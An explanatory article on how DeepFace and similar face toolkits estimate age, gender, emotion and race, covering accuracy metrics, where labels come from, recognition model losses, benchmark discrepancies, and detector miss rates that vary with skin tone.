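# DeepFace and similar face-recognition toolkits: how accurately they estimate age, gender, emotion and race

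## What face toolkits estimate and how accuracy is measured

DeepFace is a free, open-source Python library for analysing photographs of faces. Sefik Serengil develops it and has described it in several papers with Alper Ozpinar. The library can check whether two faces belong to the same person, and it can estimate a person's age, gender, emotion and race from a single picture. Researchers and companies use the estimates to label faces in bulk without paying people to look at each one. Other toolkits, including FairFace, InsightFace, MiVOLO, FaceReader and Py-Feat, do some of the same work. Whether a column of ages or races from these programs should be used like ordinary data depends on what the programs estimate and what their makers checked them against.

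### From photograph to estimate

To a computer, a photo is a grid of coloured pixels, with nothing to mark where the faces are. DeepFace's documentation divides face recognition into five stages: detect, align, normalise, represent and verify.

A face detector finds each face in an image and draws a box around it, so the snapshot becomes two small pictures, one per friend. Alignment then rotates each picture until the eyes are level. Normalisation puts the pictures into the form the later networks expect. According to the DeepFace README, those networks accept only one image size, and stretching a face to fit would deform it, so the software resizes the picture and fills the leftover space with black pixels.

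Errors in face detection and alignment carry through to the final estimates. According to the DeepFace README, detection increases recognition accuracy by up to 42% and alignment by up to 6%. The toolkit can't estimate age or race for a face the detector misses, and it may estimate both for a face on a poster in the background.

A recognition model is a network that represents a face as a list of numbers, called an embedding. FaceNet, one of the models DeepFace offers, has versions that produce 128 or 512 numbers. The network is trained to produce similar embeddings for two pictures of the same person and dissimilar ones for pictures of different people. To verify whether two pictures show the same person, DeepFace by default computes the cosine similarity of their embeddings *a* and *b*, which is (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖) and equals 1 when the embeddings point in exactly the same direction.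 It reports a match if the similarity is above a set threshold. To find a particular person in a folder of photographs, it repeats the comparison for every face in the folder.

Attribute estimation follows this path only through normalisation. An attribute model then takes the prepared crop of one face and outputs an age or a label, without comparing it to a second photograph. For race or emotion, the network scores each of its classes and the software picks the highest. If one friend's face scores 0.48 for Latino and 0.41 for white, the spreadsheet will read "latino", and nobody can tell how close the two scores were unless the user kept them.

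Serengil made DeepFace's age, gender and race models from VGG-Face, a face-recognition model, by transfer learning, which means retraining only the last layers of an existing network for a new task. However, a good score on recognition is not evidence of a good score on attributes. According to the documentation, the recognition models that DeepFace wraps have passed the human level of 97.53%, a figure that concerns only identity.

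### Which toolkit estimates what

The toolkits differ in purpose and in what they estimate. *FairFace* (Karkkainen and Joo, 2021) is a collection of face photographs balanced by race, published with models trained on it. The models estimate an age band, not an exact age. *MiVOLO* (Kuprashevich and Tolstykh, 2023) uses an image of the whole person as well as the face, so it can still produce an estimate when the face is hidden. InsightFace is mainly a recognition library, but most of its downloads include age and gender models. *Py-Feat* (Cheong, Jolly and colleagues, 2023) is a free toolbox for psychologists who study facial expressions, and its newer network is *face_multitask_v2*. FaceReader is a commercial program for the same kind of research, and Noldus' *FaceReader 10* manual lists its outputs.

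| Toolkit | Age | Gender | Race | Emotion or expression | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFace | in years | two classes | six classes | seven classes | DeepFace |
| FairFace | nine bands | two classes | seven or four classes | none | Karkkainen and Joo |
| InsightFace (Python library) | yes | yes | none | none | InsightFace |
| MiVOLO | in years | two classes | none | none | Kuprashevich and Tolstykh |
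| FaceReader 10 | yes | yes | none | six expressions, neutral and contempt | Noldus |
| Py-Feat | none | none | none | seven classes | Py-Feat |

DeepFace is the only one of these toolkits that estimates age, gender, emotion and race. FaceReader estimates age, gender and whether the person wears glasses, as well as expression. Its launch press release, Noldus' *Software detects and analyzes facial expressions*, also advertised ethnicity and facial hair, but neither is listed for version 10. InsightFace's range depends on the product. InsightFace's *InspireFace* describes a separate kit for phones and other small devices, which adds expression to age and gender.

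Dlib is a C++ library that many face projects use for detection and alignment. Karkkainen and Joo used it to crop the photographs in FairFace, and DeepFace wraps it as both a detector and a recognition model. Dlib's author, Davis King, also keeps a companion repository, which Ecosyste.ms' *dlib-models* lists as trained model files for Dlib's example programs. According to the README of *age-and-gender*, a small Python package built on these files, they include an age predictor, contributed by Cydral Technology, and a gender classifier. Dlib therefore has models for two of the four attributes, available as separate downloads, but DeepFace doesn't use either for its own age and gender estimates.

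### Two DeepFaces and two OpenFaces

In 2014 Facebook published a face-recognition network, also named DeepFace, that compared faces for identity and did not estimate attributes. Serengil's library has no connection with the company, but it includes a version of Facebook's network among the recognition models a user can pick. The library's README gives this version a measured score of 69.0%, well below the 97.3% in the original study. Serengil attributes such gaps to differences in detection and normalisation, and to the library's use of re-implementations where research groups never released their trained weights.

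People do confuse the DeepFace library with Facebook's face-recognition system of the same name. A student report comparing DeepFace with FairFace, for instance, cites Serengil and Ozpinar's paper but credits the library to a team at Facebook. A reader who believes that will wrongly assume that a large company's research laboratory backs the library's race and emotion labels.

OpenFace is also the name of two unrelated programs. The one that DeepFace wraps is a recognition model that produces embeddings. The one that psychologists cite, by Baltrusaitis and colleagues, locates facial landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and measures action units, the small muscle movements that make up expressions. Cheong and colleagues called it the most widely used open-source software for that purpose. It has since reached version 3.0, which also classifies emotions. Researchers who write only "we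 used OpenFace" in a methods section could mean either program, though the type of output usually shows which.

### How to read an error figure

For age in years, the usual measure is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the miss:

MAE = (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|) / n

Here each *e* is an estimated age minus a true age. If three people aged 20, 40 and 60 get estimates of 24, 40 and 52, the estimates are off by 4, 0 and 8 years and the MAE is 4. DeepFace's documentation gives the error of its age model as "± 4.65 MAE". Despite the plus-or-minus sign, 4.65 years is an average, and individual estimates can be off by more. Kuprashevich and Tolstykh also report the share of estimates within five years of the label. One MiVOLO model has an MAE of 3.99 years on their own test set, and about 71% of its estimates fall within five years, so more than a quarter are off by more than that.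 MAE also doesn't show whether estimates are too high or too low. A model that adds four years to everybody's age has the same MAE as one that is four years too high for half the people and four too low for the rest. That difference would matter a good deal to a shop checking its customers' ages.

For labels in bands or classes, the usual measure is accuracy, the share of all faces given the right label. The same MiVOLO model puts 61.07% of faces in the correct one of FairFace's nine age bands. This looks much worse than a four-year error mostly because the scoring ignores how far off each estimate is. A 29-year-old whom the model puts at 30 counts as an error, while a 39-year-old put at 30 counts as correct because both ages fall in the same band.

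Accuracy has a worse fault, which an invented example shows. A gender model labels 100 photographs, 80 of men and 20 of women. It gets every man right and half the women wrong. A confusion matrix, a table of true labels against predicted labels, lays out what happened:

| | Labelled "man" | Labelled "woman" |
|---|---|---|
| Men (80) | 80 | 0 |
| Women (20) | 10 | 10 |

Suppose a model labels the gender of 100 faces, 80 of men and 20 of women, and gets 90 right. Its accuracy is 90%. Its recall, the share of a group's faces that it labels correctly, is 100% for men but 50% for women, no better than random guessing. Someone who used the model to count the crowd would also report that 10% were women, when the true share is 20%.

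In real test sets too, overall accuracy can hide errors on a small group. Kuprashevich and Tolstykh list 10,954 images in FairFace's validation set, including 3,300 of people in their twenties and 118 of people aged 70 or over. A model could get all 118 wrong and lose only about one percentage point of overall accuracy.

DeepFace's documentation lists 97.44% accuracy, 96.29% precision and 95.05% recall for its gender model. Precision is the share of faces given a label that really belong under it. Precision and recall each describe one gender at a time, and the documentation does not specify which, but recall for the other gender can be calculated. If *p* is the first gender's share of the test faces, 95.05% recall means the model mislabels 4.95% of that group, or 0.0495*p* of all faces. The precision figure implies that it wrongly puts another 0.0366*p* into the group. Together these must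 equal the overall error of 0.0256, so *p* is about 0.30. Recall for the other gender is then about 98.5%, which means the model got one gender wrong roughly three times as often as the other, a difference that the overall accuracy figure does not show.

Some projects report macro-F1, which is harder to inflate. The F1 score combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), and macro-F1 averages it over the classes with equal weight, so a rare expression such as disgust counts as much as a common one. Py-Feat's newer network has a macro-F1 of 0.849 on the emotion photographs and labels in RAF-DB, but the same network scores 0.330 on those in AffectNet.

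Because of gaps like that, an out-of-domain test, which uses images from a source the model was not trained on, deserves more trust than a test on held-back images from the training collection. In age estimation, the MiVOLO model with an MAE of 3.99 years on its training collection had an MAE of 5.55 years on AgeDB, a different set of photographs. The two results are not perfectly comparable, since the model was given the body as well as the face in the first test but only the face in the AgeDB test. But a user's own photographs nearly always come from a new source, so the larger error is the more realistic one to expect.

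### What counts as the right answer

All of these measures compare an estimate with a label and treat the label as correct. The source of the label differs a lot between attributes.

Age is the easiest of the four attributes to verify, because it can be calculated from a birth date and the date of the photograph, but large collections rarely have documents to confirm those dates. The ages in ETH Zurich's *IMDB-WIKI*, a set of more than 500,000 face images, were calculated this way, and its creators do not guarantee that they are accurate. Researchers also distinguish real age from apparent age, the age other people would guess from the picture. Kuprashevich and Tolstykh took the labels for MiVOLO's benchmark from crowd workers' votes. A mean absolute error (MAE) of 3.99 years on that benchmark is therefore the average difference from the crowd's guesses, which may differ from the people's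 real ages.

Age can be checked against a documented birth date, but gender and race have no equivalent record. Their labels are either self-reported, meaning the person photographed gave them (on a survey form, for instance), or perceived, meaning people looking at the photograph assigned them. Collections gathered from the web mostly use perceived labels, since nobody asked the people in the pictures. According to the model card of *age gender race prediction*, a model on the sharing site Hugging Face, such models therefore estimate how others perceive a face, not what the person is.

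The kind of label a study needs depends on its question. A study of whether landlords treat applicants differently by appearance needs perceived race, because the landlords also have only appearance to judge by. Self-reports are needed to measure how many members of a profession identify as Black, since a model that matched perceived labels perfectly could still give the wrong total. For gender, a toolkit with only two classes also has no correct output for a person who identifies with neither.

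Developers choose which race classes a model uses, and their lists differ. DeepFace has a single Asian class alongside Indian, Middle Eastern, Latino, white and Black. FairFace's larger model splits East Asian from Southeast Asian, and its smaller one has only white, Black, Asian and Indian. The Hugging Face model offers an optional four-class output that counts Middle Eastern faces as white, to match a United States census convention. The same face can therefore have different race labels in two columns of one results file, even though the network computed the same thing. Comparing two toolkits on race requires merging classes first, and how they are merged can change the scores.

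In posed collections, an emotion label is the expression the experimenter asked for, such as an angry face. In other collections, raters look at a picture and choose the word that fits. AffectNet, which Cheong and colleagues use to test Py-Feat, contains about 440,000 images from search engines that people labeled by hand with emotion categories. According to Noldus' *FaceReader 10: How does FaceReader work?*, FaceReader is similarly based on more than 100,000 manually annotated images. Coding action units requires less interpretation, since a coder records only which muscles moved, but it is slower than choosing an emotion word. Training takes about 100 hours, and coding a minute of video can take an hour. Neither the experimenter's instruction nor the rater's choice records what the person felt, and psychologists dispute how reliably an expression shows a feeling at all. A high score on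 "angry" therefore means that the toolkit matched the instruction or the raters' impression.

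## The detectors and recognition models that DeepFace wraps

Other groups designed most of the networks inside DeepFace. The library offers ten recognition models and ten face detectors, some in several versions, and a user picks one of each by name. According to the DeepFace README, the strongest recognition models are VGG-Face, FaceNet, ArcFace and Dlib. The choice of recognition model affects identity checks but not the library's estimates of age, gender, emotion and race. The choice of detector does affect those estimates, because it determines which people get one.

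### Four ways to learn an embedding

Parkhi, Vedaldi and Zisserman of the Visual Geometry Group at Oxford published VGG-Face in 2015. They trained the network to identify 2,622 celebrities from photographs. Its last layer outputs a probability for each celebrity, and training minimizes the loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability of the correct name. The loss is 0.11 for a confident right answer (*p* = 0.9) and 2.30 for a confident wrong one (*p* = 0.1 for the correct name). The celebrity names do not help with photographs of other people, so DeepFace drops the last layer and keeps the 4,096 numbers that feed into it. Those numbers had to capture what distinguishes one celebrity from another, and they also distinguish people the network was not trained on.

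FaceNet, which Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin designed at Google, skips the names and trains directly on distances. Each training example is a triplet: an anchor photograph *a*, a second photograph *p* of the same person, and a photograph *n* of somebody else. If *f* is the network's embedding, scaled to length 1, the triplet loss is

L = max(0, ‖*f*(*a*) − *f*(*p*)‖² − ‖*f*(*a*) − *f*(*n*)‖² + α)

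The margin α, 0.2 in the original work, is how much larger the squared distance to the stranger must be than the squared distance to the same person. Suppose the squared distance is 0.5 to the same person and 0.6 to the stranger. The gap is only 0.1, so the loss is 0.1 and training continues to widen the gap. Once the gap reaches 0.2, the loss is zero and the triplet no longer contributes to training. Most random triplets reach that point quickly, so the Google team searched for difficult ones.

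ArcFace (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2019) goes back to naming people and makes the task harder on purpose. Every person in the training set has a direction in the embedding space, and θⱼ is the angle between a photograph's embedding and the direction for person *j*. If *y* is the correct person, the loss is

L = −log [ exp(*s* cos(θ_y + *m*)) / ( exp(*s* cos(θ_y + *m*)) + Σ_{j≠y} exp(*s* cos θⱼ) ) ]

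Here *s* is a scaling constant and *m* is the additive angular margin, 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) in the standard version. For a photograph 40 degrees from its own person's direction and 60 degrees from the nearest stranger's, the cosines without the margin are 0.77 and 0.50, so the correct person scores higher. The margin lowers the first cosine to 0.36, below the stranger's. Training therefore groups each person's photographs much more tightly than plain classification would.

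Dlib's recognition network also learns from distances, but its loss uses a fixed cut-off of about 0.6. It penalises two photographs of the same person if they are farther apart than that, and photographs of different people if they are closer, with a small margin on either side. FaceNet's loss only requires a photograph to be closer to another of the same person than to one of someone else, whatever the actual distances. Because dlib trains with the same cut-off for everyone, a distance of 0.6 means roughly the same thing for each person and can serve as the match threshold with little adjustment.

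All four methods need to know who is in each photograph. None of them needs anybody's age, gender or race.

### From distance to match

The cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity, and two faces match if their distance is below the threshold. Users can instead choose the Euclidean distance, √Σ(*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*)², computed either on the raw embeddings or after scaling each one to length 1. For scaled embeddings, the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance, so both measures rank pairs of faces in the same order.

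*A Benchmark of Facial Recognition Pipelines and Co-Usability Performances of Modules* (Serengil and Özpınar, 2024) tested every combination of nine recognition models, three distances, six detectors plus no detector, and alignment on or off, for a total of 378 set-ups. ArcFace with the RetinaFace detector and alignment scored 96.6% with cosine distance but 85.2% with raw Euclidean distance, probably because ArcFace's loss uses only angles, so the length of an embedding has no fixed meaning. The README's advice that no distance measure outperforms the others is about right for VGG-Face and Dlib, but not for ArcFace.

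Serengil and Özpınar set thresholds using pairs of photographs already labelled as the same person or different people. They used C4.5, a decision-tree algorithm, to find the distance that best separates the two groups, as measured by information gain. Different models produce distances on different scales, so a threshold for one model does not apply to another.

Even for one model, the best threshold varies with the photographs being compared. Subramanian and Namboodiri (2023), in *On Attribute Aware Open-Set Face Verification*, sorted pairs by whether both faces, one face or neither had a given attribute, such as glasses, and found that each group had its own best threshold. Using the three thresholds cut the equal error rate (the error at the setting where false matches and false rejections are equally common) by over one percentage point. However, they used human labels for the attributes,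 and an automatic glasses detector would add its own mistakes. Consistent with their findings, the pairs that Serengil and Özpınar's models repeatedly got wrong were mostly two photographs of the same person, often with sunglasses or a cap in one of them, or with a different age or expression.

### Measured and declared scores

For most of its recognition models, the DeepFace README lists both the accuracy measured inside the library and the accuracy the original developers reported. The test photographs come from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a collection of 13,233 images of 5,749 people. Serengil and Özpınar used its test set of 1,000 pairs, half of which show the same person twice, so guessing would score 50%.

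| Recognition model | Measured | Declared | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, 512 numbers | 98.4% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| FaceNet, 128 numbers | 97.4% | 99.2% | 1.8 |
| Dlib | 96.8% | 99.3% | 2.5 |
| VGG-Face | 96.7% | 98.9% | 2.2 |
| ArcFace | 96.7% | 99.5% | 2.8 |
| GhostFaceNet | 93.3% | 99.7% | 6.4 |
| SFace | 93.0% | 99.5% | 6.5 |
| OpenFace | 78.7% | 92.9% | 14.2 |
| Facebook's DeepFace | 69.0% | 97.3% | 28.3 |
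| DeepID | 66.5% | 97.4% | 30.9 |

The 2024 paper has slightly different figures for a few models (68.7% for Facebook's DeepFace, for example) and does not include GhostFaceNet. Buffalo_L, which was added to the library later, has no score in the README. DeepFace's page on the Python Package Index, where most people install it from, has carried a version of the text that omits the table and refers readers to a separate benchmarks page.

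Serengil attributes the gaps to different preparation of the photographs and to re-implemented networks, and each explains some of them. Facebook never released its trained weights, the numbers that a network learns. A developer named Swarup Ghosh trained a new network to the same design on a public collection of photographs of 8,631 people, and the 69.0% score is for that network. DeepID has a similar history. Retraining doesn't always lower the score much, though. David Sandberg retrained FaceNet from scratch, and the 512-number version has the smallest gap in the table. Serengil and Özpınar blame OpenFace's low score on re-implemented weights, but their paper also describes those weights as a conversion of the ones Carnegie Mellon University released. If the conversion was faithful, the problem is probably in how DeepFace prepares the photographs.

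Small differences in the table mean little because the test used only 1,000 pairs. One pair is a tenth of a percentage point, and the margin of error around a score of 97% is about one point either way. The declared scores also come mostly from a different part of LFW, with 6,000 pairs, so the choice of photographs may explain some of each gap between declared and measured scores.

The human score of 97.5% comes from Neeraj Kumar and colleagues (2009), who collected ten people's judgements on each of the 6,000 pairs. People scored 99.2% when they saw the whole photograph and 97.5% when they saw only a tight crop of the face. With the face hidden, they still scored 94.2% by using hair, clothes and background. The README says that its models have passed human accuracy, but in its table only the larger FaceNet scores above 97.5%.

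The biggest problem with the measured scores is that they are the best results for each model over 42 combinations of detector, distance and alignment, picked on the same 1,000 pairs. A user who changes nothing gets VGG-Face, cosine distance, the OpenCV detector and alignment, and that combination scored 87.2%. These are VGG-Face's scores with cosine distance:

| Detector | Alignment off | Alignment on |
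|---|---|---|
| OpenCV (the default) | 95.8% | 87.2% |
| SSD | 96.7% | 87.0% |
| Dlib | 94.1% | 94.5% |
| MTCNN | 95.5% | 95.9% |
| RetinaFace | 95.7% | 95.8% |
| MediaPipe | 93.1% | 92.9% |

With the default settings, the library got 128 pairs in 1,000 wrong. Turning alignment off cut that to 42. Serengil and Özpınar explain that OpenCV and SSD locate the eyes too imprecisely, so the software rotates some faces to the wrong angle. They advise against using alignment with either detector. The README still lists both OpenCV and alignment as defaults.

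The DeepFace README's claim that detection raises accuracy by up to 42% applies to only one model, ArcFace. Without a detector, ArcFace's accuracy fell to 54.8%, close to chance, while VGG-Face still reached 90.6%.

### Why the recognition model does not affect age or race

The DeepFace functions that compare faces or return embeddings (`verify`, `find` and `represent`) take a `model_name` argument, which selects VGG-Face, ArcFace or another recognition model. The function that estimates attributes, `analyze`, has no such argument. It takes a list of attributes and some settings for finding and cropping the face, then runs one fixed network for each attribute. Serengil built the age, gender and race networks on VGG-Face, but they have their own weights, so switching from VGG-Face to ArcFace for matching does not change the age or race estimates.

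If a methods section reports "race, estimated with DeepFace using ArcFace", the choice of ArcFace had no effect on the race labels. Recognition scores also don't show how accurately DeepFace estimates attributes, though at least one published study has confused the two. *Investigating Racial Disparities in Cancer Crowdfunding* used DeepFace to label race in portraits from GoFundMe campaigns, in a dataset of 543,143 records, and credited the library with "an accuracy rate of 97.53%". In the README, that figure is how accurately people, not DeepFace, match faces.

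### What embeddings reveal about sex, age and race

DeepFace does not predict attributes from its embeddings, but the embeddings do contain information about them. Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Identity*, trained a classifier to predict 113 attributes from FaceNet and ArcFace embeddings alone. The embeddings came from photographs in LFW and in CelebA, which has over 200,000 pictures of celebrities. The researchers used 70% of the data for training and 30% for testing, with nobody appearing in both sets. The scores are balanced accuracies, the average of the recall for people with the attribute and the recall for people without it, so guessing gives 50%.

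| Attribute | Photographs | FaceNet | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | CelebA | 98.9% | 98.4% |
| Young | CelebA | 85.5% | 83.6% |
| Male | LFW | 98.3% | 83.9% |
| Senior | LFW | 99.6% | 83.9% |
| Asian | LFW | 95.5% | 66.2% |
| Black | LFW | 95.3% | 63.2% |
| White | LFW | 97.4% | 73.6% |
| Indian | LFW | 85.2% | 50.2% |

The classifier could also identify glasses, beards and hair colour, which a recognition model is supposed to ignore. Smiling was harder to identify, with scores of 80.1% for FaceNet and 71.7% for ArcFace on CelebA.

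The LFW figures for FaceNet are probably too high. The LFW labels came from another program's scores, and Terhörst and colleagues kept only the clear cases, discarding about half of the labels. This removed borderline faces, on which any classifier would do worse. Terhörst and colleagues suspected that the ArcFace figures were low because ArcFace arranges the same information in a more complicated way and their classifier had too few LFW examples to learn it.

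A much larger experiment supports them. Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPER*, trained classifiers on ArcFace embeddings of about 3.1 million photographs and tested them on people from other collections. The best classifier reached a balanced accuracy of 96.0% for gender and 90.0% for four ethnic groups, where guessing would give 50% and 25%. A linear classifier reached only 65.1% for gender. ArcFace embeddings therefore contain this information, but extracting it requires a more flexible classifier.

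Gender information is also hard to remove from embeddings. Öztürk and colleagues tested LEACE, a method that erases the information a linear classifier could use to predict gender. Afterwards a linear classifier did no better than chance, but a neural network still scored 96.0%. Their own method, TEMPER, brought gender prediction close to chance, but it also made recognition worse. With the threshold set to allow one false match per thousand comparisons, the share of true matches recognised fell from 97.6% to 82.4%. Some loss is unavoidable, because an embedding that perfectly identifies a person with a fixed gender label also determines that label.

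The same overlap helps explain why a recognition network can serve as the base for an attribute model. *Distinct patterns of neural response to faces from different races in humans and deep networks* reports that differences between faces of different races emerge in the later layers of VGG-Face, close to where the network tells individuals apart. Because of this overlap, if a company deletes its photographs and keeps only the embeddings, someone could still infer its customers' gender and ethnicity from them. DeepFace's documentation treats embeddings as sensitive, and the library can encrypt them in a form that still allows comparisons.

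Terhörst and colleagues and Öztürk and colleagues trained their own classifiers, with their own labels and classes, so their results don't measure the accuracy of DeepFace's race labels. They show that good estimates are possible from such networks, but DeepFace itself has to be tested to find out whether its estimates are good.

### Whose faces the detectors miss

Older detectors use fairly simple methods to find faces. OpenCV's Haar cascade, DeepFace's default, compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles, since the eyes are usually darker than the cheeks. It rejects a patch of the image as soon as the patch fails one of a long series of these tests. Dlib's standard detector counts the directions of edges in small cells of the image, producing a histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), and passes the counts to a linear classifier. SSD, the single-shot detector, is a neural network trained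 on examples to detect faces.

In *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors*, Cook, Cuffney and colleagues (2025) compared three open-source face detectors after a camera kiosk failed to get usable pictures of some volunteers. The 624 volunteers used two kiosks intended for travel checks. System A, with a proprietary detector, failed to get a usable picture of 2 people, while System B, which used OpenCV's Haar cascades, failed with 44. To find out whether the detector was at fault, the team ran all three open-source detectors on the 622 photographs from System A that they could analyse. They also ran them on enrolment photographs of the volunteers, taken against a grey background with neutral expressions and no glasses or hats.

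| Detector | Missed, kiosk photographs | Missed, enrolment photographs | Predicted miss rate, lightest to darkest skin (kiosk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCV Haar cascade | 8.36% | 0.32% | 0.28% to 24.34% |
| Dlib HOG | 4.02% | 0.00% | 0.32% to 5.91% |
| SSD neural network | 0.00% | 0.00% | no misses to analyse |

The last column comes from a statistical model. Cook and colleagues measured each volunteer's skin lightness with a colour meter at the temples and fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of a miss from several characteristics at once. For OpenCV, with no glasses or head covering, their equation is

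ln(π / (1 − π)) = −4.00 − 1.00 *z*

where π is the probability of a miss and *z* is skin lightness in standard deviations from the average. The darkest skin in the sample was at *z* = −2.87, which gives π = 24%, and the lightest was at 1.89, which gives 0.28%. Both numbers are predictions for the extremes of the sample, where there are few people, and the standard error on the larger one is about 8 percentage points. The true rate for the darkest skin could well be 10% or 40%. That still leaves an enormous difference between the two ends.

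Glasses add 2.00 to the right-hand side of the equation, which raises the predicted miss rate to about 70% for somebody with the darkest skin. This figure is an extrapolation, because the team did not test whether the two effects simply add up. Self-reported race did not improve the predictions once the model included skin lightness, and Cook and colleagues think the likely cause is how cameras capture darker skin. Dlib's predicted miss rate also rose with height, from 0.02% for the shortest volunteers to 22.80% for the tallest.

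SSD found every face in the 622 photographs, so the team had no demographic gap to model. The true miss rate under those conditions is probably below about 0.5% overall, though the upper limit for any one group is higher. System A's proprietary detector showed no apparent demographic gap either.

Cook and colleagues did not test DeepFace, and its miss rates may differ because it uses its own detection settings. But its default detector is the same kind of OpenCV cascade, and photographs from the web look more like the kiosk pictures than like enrolment photographs. By default, DeepFace stops with an error when it finds no face, and a script that labels thousands of pictures will usually skip the failures. In a collection of 800 people with skin as light as the lightest in the study's sample and 200 with skin as dark as the darkest, about 798 and 151 would get labels at the predicted OpenCV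 rates. The darker-skinned share would fall from 20% to 16% before any attribute model ran. If a user turns off the error with the `enforce_detection` setting, DeepFace treats the whole picture as the face and returns an age and a race even if the picture contains no face.

Cook and colleagues recommend that software libraries retire older detectors where better ones are just as easy to use. In April 2026 OpenCV was still DeepFace's default, although changing it takes one argument. The library's `ssd` option is the same type of network as the detector that missed nobody, and the README describes it as fast, but alignment needs to be turned off because of the matching scores above. The `dlib` option uses the HOG method, which showed the gap. For accuracy the README recommends RetinaFace or MTCNN, which are slower and which Cook and colleagues did not test. A study should name its detector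 and report the number of photographs in which it found no face, since a different detector also crops the face differently and can change the label.

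## How DeepFace's age and gender models were trained and tested

The 4.65-year age error and 97.44% gender accuracy in DeepFace's documentation come from Serengil's 2019 tutorial, *Apparent Age and Gender Prediction in Keras*. (Keras is a Python library for building neural networks.) The tutorial includes the code, so readers can check how Serengil got these figures.

A group at ETH Zurich won a 2015 age-estimation competition and released its trained networks in the format of another program, Caffe. Serengil could not convert them to Keras, and instead trained new networks along the same lines for DeepFace. The competition winner's scores therefore do not apply to DeepFace. Anyone who wants the original networks can run them through OpenCV, as Serengil later explained in *Age and Gender Prediction with Deep Learning in OpenCV* (2020).

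### Portraits from Wikipedia

The training photographs came from IMDB-WIKI, the collection that Rothe, Timofte and Van Gool (2016) introduced in *Deep expectation of real and apparent age from a single image*. They automatically copied the date of birth, gender and pictures of each of the 100,000 most popular actors on the film site IMDb. They also collected profile pictures and the same details for people on Wikipedia. Dropping every image without a year left 460,723 faces from IMDb and 62,328 from Wikipedia.

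Rothe and colleagues at ETH Zurich calculated the ages by assuming that each photograph was taken in the middle of the year given in its caption. The ages can be wrong because some captions give the wrong year and many of the IMDb images are stills from films that took years to produce, but the researchers believe that most of the labels are right.

Serengil used only the Wikipedia part to save time, which also avoided most of the film stills. Some of the images were paintings, one showed a vase, and some records implied that the photo was taken before the person was born. Serengil removed images with no detected face or more than one, faces with a low detector score, records without a gender, and ages below 1 or above 100. That left 22,578 images, or 36% of the Wikipedia part.

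The test images went through the same filter as the training images. Both published scores therefore come from clear pictures of one person, and the models would probably make more errors on blurred or crowded photographs.

Serengil's age labels are also slightly less accurate than ETH Zurich's, because the code subtracts the year of birth from the year of the photograph and ignores the month. Someone born in November 1970 and photographed in March 2000 was 29 but is labelled 30. If birthdays and photographs fall evenly through the year, half of the labels are one year too high.

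ETH Zurich offers IMDB-WIKI for academic research only. DeepFace's own code is under the permissive MIT licence, but the README says the models may have other licences and tells users to check those licences before putting the library into production.

### Retraining VGG-Face

Rothe and colleagues started from VGG-16, a network already trained to sort photographs into 1,000 kinds of object. Serengil started from VGG-Face, which has the same structure but was trained on faces, and expected it to respond to facial patterns from the outset. The network has 13 convolutional layers, which detect visual patterns, and three fully connected layers, which combine them into an answer. Serengil kept the weights of the convolutional layers fixed. He replaced the last layer, which had one output for each of 2,622 celebrities, with a new one that had 101 outputs for the ages 0 to 100, then trained this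 layer and the two before it. The gender model has the same design but two outputs.

The change affects only three of the 16 layers, but those three hold most of the network's weights. Wolfram's *Age Estimation VGG-16 Trained on IMDB-WIKI Data* lists 134,674,341 weights for ETH Zurich's version, which has the same structure. About 120 million of them, or 89%, are in the last three layers. Serengil had 15,905 training photographs, one for every 7,500 adjustable weights. A network with so many adjustable weights and so few photographs can memorise its training pictures and then do badly on new ones, a problem known as overfitting.

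Serengil limited overfitting by training briefly. The code ran 250 rounds, each on 256 randomly chosen photographs, so it used each training photograph about four times on average. After each round, it measured the loss on the test photographs and saved the network if that loss was the lowest so far.

The small training set probably reduced accuracy somewhat. Rothe and colleagues trained on 260,282 images from IMDB-WIKI and balanced the ages so that the network would not learn mainly from the most common ones. Serengil's code does not balance the ages. In another experiment on a different celebrity collection, Rothe and colleagues got an MAE of 4.79 years after training on 145,275 images with automatic labels, compared with 6.52 years after training on 7,600 manually cleaned images.

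Serengil reports that the version built on VGG-Face outperformed one built on the ordinary VGG network, but gives no figures, so it is hard to judge whether VGG-Face was the better starting point.

### From 101 classes to one age

Rothe and colleagues treated each year of age as a separate class. Their network gives every class a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. They decided against a network with a single output in years because they found such networks unstable to train, since a few badly wrong estimates produce very large corrections.

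Serengil trained the age model with the same loss as VGG-Face, −log *p*, where *p* is now the probability of the labelled age. This loss takes no account of how close a wrong answer is. For a 30-year-old, putting the remaining probability on 31 costs as much as putting it on 80. The distance between ages comes in only afterwards, when the code converts the probabilities into an expected value:

E = 0 × *p*₀ + 1 × *p*₁ + 2 × *p*₂ + … + 100 × *p*₁₀₀

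Here *p*₀ is the probability of age 0, *p*₁ that of age 1, and so on. Suppose the network gives a 33-year-old's face these probabilities, with zero for all other ages:

| Age | Probability | Age × probability |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 0.10 | 2.8 |
| 30 | 0.30 | 9.0 |
| 33 | 0.20 | 6.6 |
| 36 | 0.25 | 9.0 |
| 40 | 0.15 | 6.0 |
| Total | 1.00 | 33.4 |

For one face with a true age of 33, the most probable age is 30 and the expected value is 33.4, which Serengil's scoring code truncates to 33. Exact accuracy uses the most probable age, so this face counts as a mistake. The mean absolute error (MAE) uses the truncated expected value, so the face adds an error of zero. In the tutorial's example, a still of Marlon Brando in *The Godfather*, the most probable age was 44 and the expected value was 48, Brando's age in 1972.

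Rothe and colleagues found that, on photographs from the 2015 competition, using the expected value instead of the most probable age reduced the MAE from 7.08 to 5.97 years for a network that had not trained on IMDB-WIKI. For their best network, which had trained on IMDB-WIKI, it reduced the MAE from 3.52 to 3.25 years. A network with the same training but a single output in years had an MAE of 3.65 years.

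The expected value tends to be too high for very young children and too low for very old people. If the network gives a three-year-old a 90% probability of being 3 and a 10% probability of being 30, the estimate is 5.7, since there are almost no younger ages to balance the 30.

Serengil's age model picked the exact year for only 24.3% of the test images. That is compatible with a mean absolute error of 4.65 years if the other 75.7% of estimates were off by about 6.1 years on average. This check is rough because the two scores come from different estimates.

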